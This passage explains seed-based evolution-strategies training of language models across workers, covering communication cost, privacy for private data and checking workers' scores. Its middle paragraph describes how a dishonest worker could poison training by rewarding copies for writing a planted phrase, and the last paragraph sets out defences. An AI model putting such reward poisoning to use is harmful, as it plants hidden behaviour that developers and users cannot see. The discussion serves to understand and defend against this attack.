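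Here $\tilde{R}_i$ is the normalised reward and $\eta$ is the step size. A short seed is enough to regenerate all the noise for one copy. In *DART-ES* (2026), the system sends seeds to the workers. Each worker adds the noise from a seed to its model one layer at a time, measures the reward and moves on to the next seed.

A worker in such a network would need to return only one score per seed. Anyone with the old weights could calculate the new ones from the seeds and scores, apart from rounding differences, so the trainer wouldn't have to broadcast the weights every round. Nobody needs the memory for backpropagation. A hospital could score the copies on its private records and reveal far less than it would by sending a gradient, although many scores over a long run might still leak some information.

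The trainer chooses the directions, so a dishonest worker can only lie about how well each one worked. If the trainer normalises scores as GRPO normalises rewards, none of the $N$ scores can be more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. But a worker could score each copy by how often it writes a planted phrase instead of by how well it solves the problems. The combined update would then move the model toward the phrase as well as toward correct answers.

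If a worker returns only a score, the trainer has no text to inspect and would have to run the same copy again to check the score. If the worker also returns its completions, the trainer can recompute the rewards and check the token probabilities under that copy's weights, which is faster than generating new text. This would work for public problems but not for a hospital's private records.
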